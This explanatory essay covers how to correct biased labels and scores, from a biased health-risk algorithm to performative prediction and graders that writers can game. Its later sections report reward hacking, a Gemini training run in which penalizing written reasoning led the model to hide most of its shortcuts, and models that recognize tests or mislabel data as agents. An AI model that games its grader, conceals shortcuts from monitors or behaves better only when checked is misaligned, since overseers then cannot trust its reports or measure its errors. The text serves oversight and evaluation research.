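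A user relying on the cost records would have estimated E[cost | score], but the program needed E[need | score]. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost measure would have passed conventional validity tests because it was reliable and predicted the use of care well.

Changing the predicted outcome helped much more than improving the cost predictions could have. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. A hospital that can't retrain the algorithm could still fit a correction to its own health records. In a simulation, the researchers kept the original scores but chose the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level. Black patients then made up 26.9% of those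 enrolled.

Doctors made the enrollment decisions for many of these patients, using the scores and information from medical records. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random at each score level. So the doctors' judgment corrected only a small part of the bias.

A user can compare several possible outcomes before fitting a correction. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* did this with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, which was enough to identify which of three outcomes introduced the least bias. But someone must first think of the better outcome and record it. A count of diagnosed illnesses is also imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

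### Answers that take years

If an AI system predicts whether a patient's cancer will return within five years, nobody can fully check its forecasts for five years, and by then the hospital will probably have replaced the system.

Fitting a correction only to the cases that resolve early can be worse than waiting. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 cancer patients a 40% chance of recurrence within five years, this is right on average, and the recurrences are spread evenly over that time. After one year, the cancer has returned in 80 patients, and the other 920 cases are still unsettled. All the settled cases are recurrences, so a correction fitted to them would raise every forecast towards 100%.

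The user can avoid this by including only patients whose five years are over. Or the user can also ask the system for one-year forecasts and check them against all 1,000 patients. That gives a fair result much sooner, but the system might be accurate about the first year and badly wrong about the fifth.

### Checkers who know less than the AI

Labels become less useful when the AI is better at the task than the person checking it. Suppose an AI answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a human checker answers 85% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18.5% of the questions, and the AI will be right on 77% of those. A user who treats the checker's answers as the truth will measure the AI's accuracy as 81.5%, and replacing the AI's answers with the checker's will lower the actual accuracy from 95% to 85%.

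If the user knew the checker's accuracy and knew that the errors were independent, they could recover the right figure:

(0.815 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.95.

But the user needs better answers from somewhere else to learn either of these things.

Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. One approach is to divide a hard task into parts that people can judge, which helps only if they can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some parts will still require difficult judgments, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI is secretly working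 against its developers.

The parts can also share errors. Suppose four studies each have a 10% chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it once in 10,000 cases. If they all rely on the same faulty assumption, all four could miss it 10% of the time. An overseer who wrongly assumes independence will be far too confident that the system is safe.

Giving checkers more time and access to the internet may not be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that an AI system was correct most of the time but not always. In one of their studies, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalyzed data from earlier work with more hopeful results and concluded that people had probably done well there partly because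 they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### What audits and other checks can miss

Careful expert audits of a random sample are usually the best substitute for an objective measurement. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), one expert in machine learning and one in finance each audited a random sample of AI-generated problems, solving each problem before looking at the reference answer. They found errors in 3% of the machine learning problems and none of the finance problems. Each problem took about 24 minutes, so an audit of 200 would take about 80 hours. Solving the problem first keeps the expert from being swayed by the AI's answer, but it doesn't reveal a misconception that the expert and the AI share, and neither field had a second expert who could catch one. Random audits also miss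 most rare errors.

Users can avoid relying on an expert's opinion by including tasks whose answers will become known later, such as forecasts that will soon resolve or experiments already under way. If human checkers judge the same tasks before the answers arrive, users can also measure the checkers' errors, including those they share with the AI. But success on these tasks doesn't guarantee success on questions that never get a clear answer, such as whether a company chose the right strategy. Afrin and Shihab's tests showed how often a correction fitted in one domain does harm in another.

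A user can check a model's consistency without a true answer, for example by testing whether the chances it gives for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But a model that gives 60% and 40% passes this check even if the events it rates at 60% happen only 30% of the time. A user can also look for wrong reference answers among the questions that strong AI models appear to get wrong, as in the finance and machine-learning audit. That search will miss any wrong reference answer that the models also give.

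Agreement between several AI models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models can share errors. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other more than with human annotators. *CARE* (2026) attributes some of the errors AI judges share to common influences, such as an answer's length or formality, and tries to estimate those influences when combining the judges' scores. This method can reduce a shared error only if it can use the pattern of scores to separate the influence from the answer's quality.

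### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a correction fitted to perfect labels can fail once people respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's argument, made long ago, that a widely published economic forecast would be wrong because it would change what people did. Researchers now use the term performative prediction for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

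Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on the prediction rule θ in use. A rule's performative risk is its average error on the cases that arise once people are using it:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Publishing a corrected forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect a jam, so that if a traffic app announces a chance p of a jam, the actual chance is 0.9 − 0.6p. When the app announces 90%, jams occur on only 36% of days. If a user learns from this record to read 90% as 36% and publishes the lower figure, drivers will return and jams will occur on 68% of days. Refitting the correction gives 68%, and publishing that figure produces jams on 49% of days. With further refits, the swings shrink and the forecast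 settles at 56%, where it matches the outcome it causes. If a ten-point change in the forecast moved the outcome by more than ten points in the opposite direction, the swings would grow with each refit.

A forecast that affects its own outcome can be accurate and still be bad to publish. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions affect them, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if analysts announce 5%, but a 90% chance if they announce 90% and frighten its depositors. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but publishing the second makes the bank far more likely to fail.

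### When people write for the corrected score

A correction for an AI grader can change the answers that people submit. Suppose a grader adds 2 points for every confident claim in an answer, useful or not. In past answers, writers made one such claim per 100 words. The user recorded the length of each answer but not the number of claims, so the regression gives a bias of 2 points per 100 words, which the user subtracts. On past answers, the corrected score equals the true quality. Then the user offers a prize for the highest corrected score, and some writers start to fit more claims into fewer words.

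| Answer | True quality | Words | Claims | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, old style | 60 | 300 | 3 | 66 | 60 |
| Ordinary answer, new style | 60 | 200 | 6 | 72 | 68 |
| Better answer, old style | 64 | 300 | 3 | 70 | 64 |

The ordinary answer in the new style now scores higher than the better one. Writers also have a reason to leave out useful material. If a 100-word safety warning makes an answer 1 point better but contains no confident claims, deleting the warning raises the corrected score by 1 point.

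Refitting the correction once most writers make three claims per 100 words gives an estimated bias of 6 points per 100 words. The new-style answer then gets the right score of 60, but the better answer in the old style gets 70 − 18 = 52. A user who had subtracted 2 points per claim would have scored all three answers correctly from the start. To do that, the user has to know that the grader responds to the number of claims, and that length was only correlated with it in the old record.

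The writers in this example only have to notice what scores well. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that attacks on a model, in which someone changes an input as little as possible to get a different output, are also performative prediction. Keeping the correction secret would slow attackers down, but anyone who can submit many answers and see the scores can work out much of it.

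### Training on a corrected score

Training an AI on a corrected score applies far more pressure than a prize does, because the training process can try millions of answers. Simply picking the highest-scoring answers favors those that the score overrates. Suppose a corrected score is right on average, and that true quality and the score's remaining error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 points above average, but only half of the difference will come from higher quality. The other half, about 1.8 points, will be error, even though the score has no bias across all 100 answers.

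A regression fitted to ordinary answers would halve each answer's lead, so it could correct for this kind of selection. But repeated training produces answers unlike those in the record, as the prize did, and the old regression may not apply to them. Developers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well in a way they did not intend.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals that the model is taking a shortcut to get a good score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalize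 what a model writes in its reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

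An overseer who counted shortcuts from the written reasoning would have been badly misled. At the start, the model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts, so the overseer could have estimated the total by dividing the number of mentions by 0.888. If mentions then fell by 61%, so would the estimate, even though the solutions showed about a quarter more signs of shortcuts than before. The 61% is the drop in how often the model used words related to shortcuts, so the number of shortcuts mentioned at least once might have fallen much less. Counting those would still have missed more than a third of the shortcuts by the end.

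Developers can also reduce reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A user who still assumed an older model's rate of cheating would then underrate the new one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If it proves reliable, developers could use it to predict some of these changes, but most users can't see how a vendor trains its models.

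### A system that behaves differently when checked

Reward hacking does not require a model to know that anyone is checking its work, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A system that could recognize checks and deliberately behave better during them would cause a different problem. Every correction fitted to a checked sample assumes that

P(error | output, context, checked) = P(error | output, context, not checked).

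Suppose a system makes errors in 2% of the cases that people check and 10% of the cases they don't check. A user who checks 200 of 10,000 cases would estimate about 200 errors in total, but there would be 984. Checking more cases in the same way would make the user more certain of the wrong rate.

Choosing cases at random normally makes the two rates equal, but only if the system can't detect which cases the user has chosen. The safest method is to choose them from ordinary work after the system has finished it, because the system then has no sign of the check to detect. Anchor sets and special test environments are more vulnerable because they may look different from real work. Even checks on finished work fail if the system can hide its errors from the people checking.

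There is some evidence that models can notice when they are being tested and that this can change what they do. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests for the abilities a model would need to evade oversight, on the grounds that a model without them is very unlikely to succeed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which the failures of leading models acting as agents included mislabeling, which directly concerns anyone who uses AI-made labels. But recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior. Researchers quoted in the newsletter onexerxes found that it sometimes made Gemini more likely to take undesired actions. A user who suspects that a system can recognize checks therefore can't assume that its error rate is higher in real use than in the checks, and can't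 adjust for any difference without checking ordinary work.
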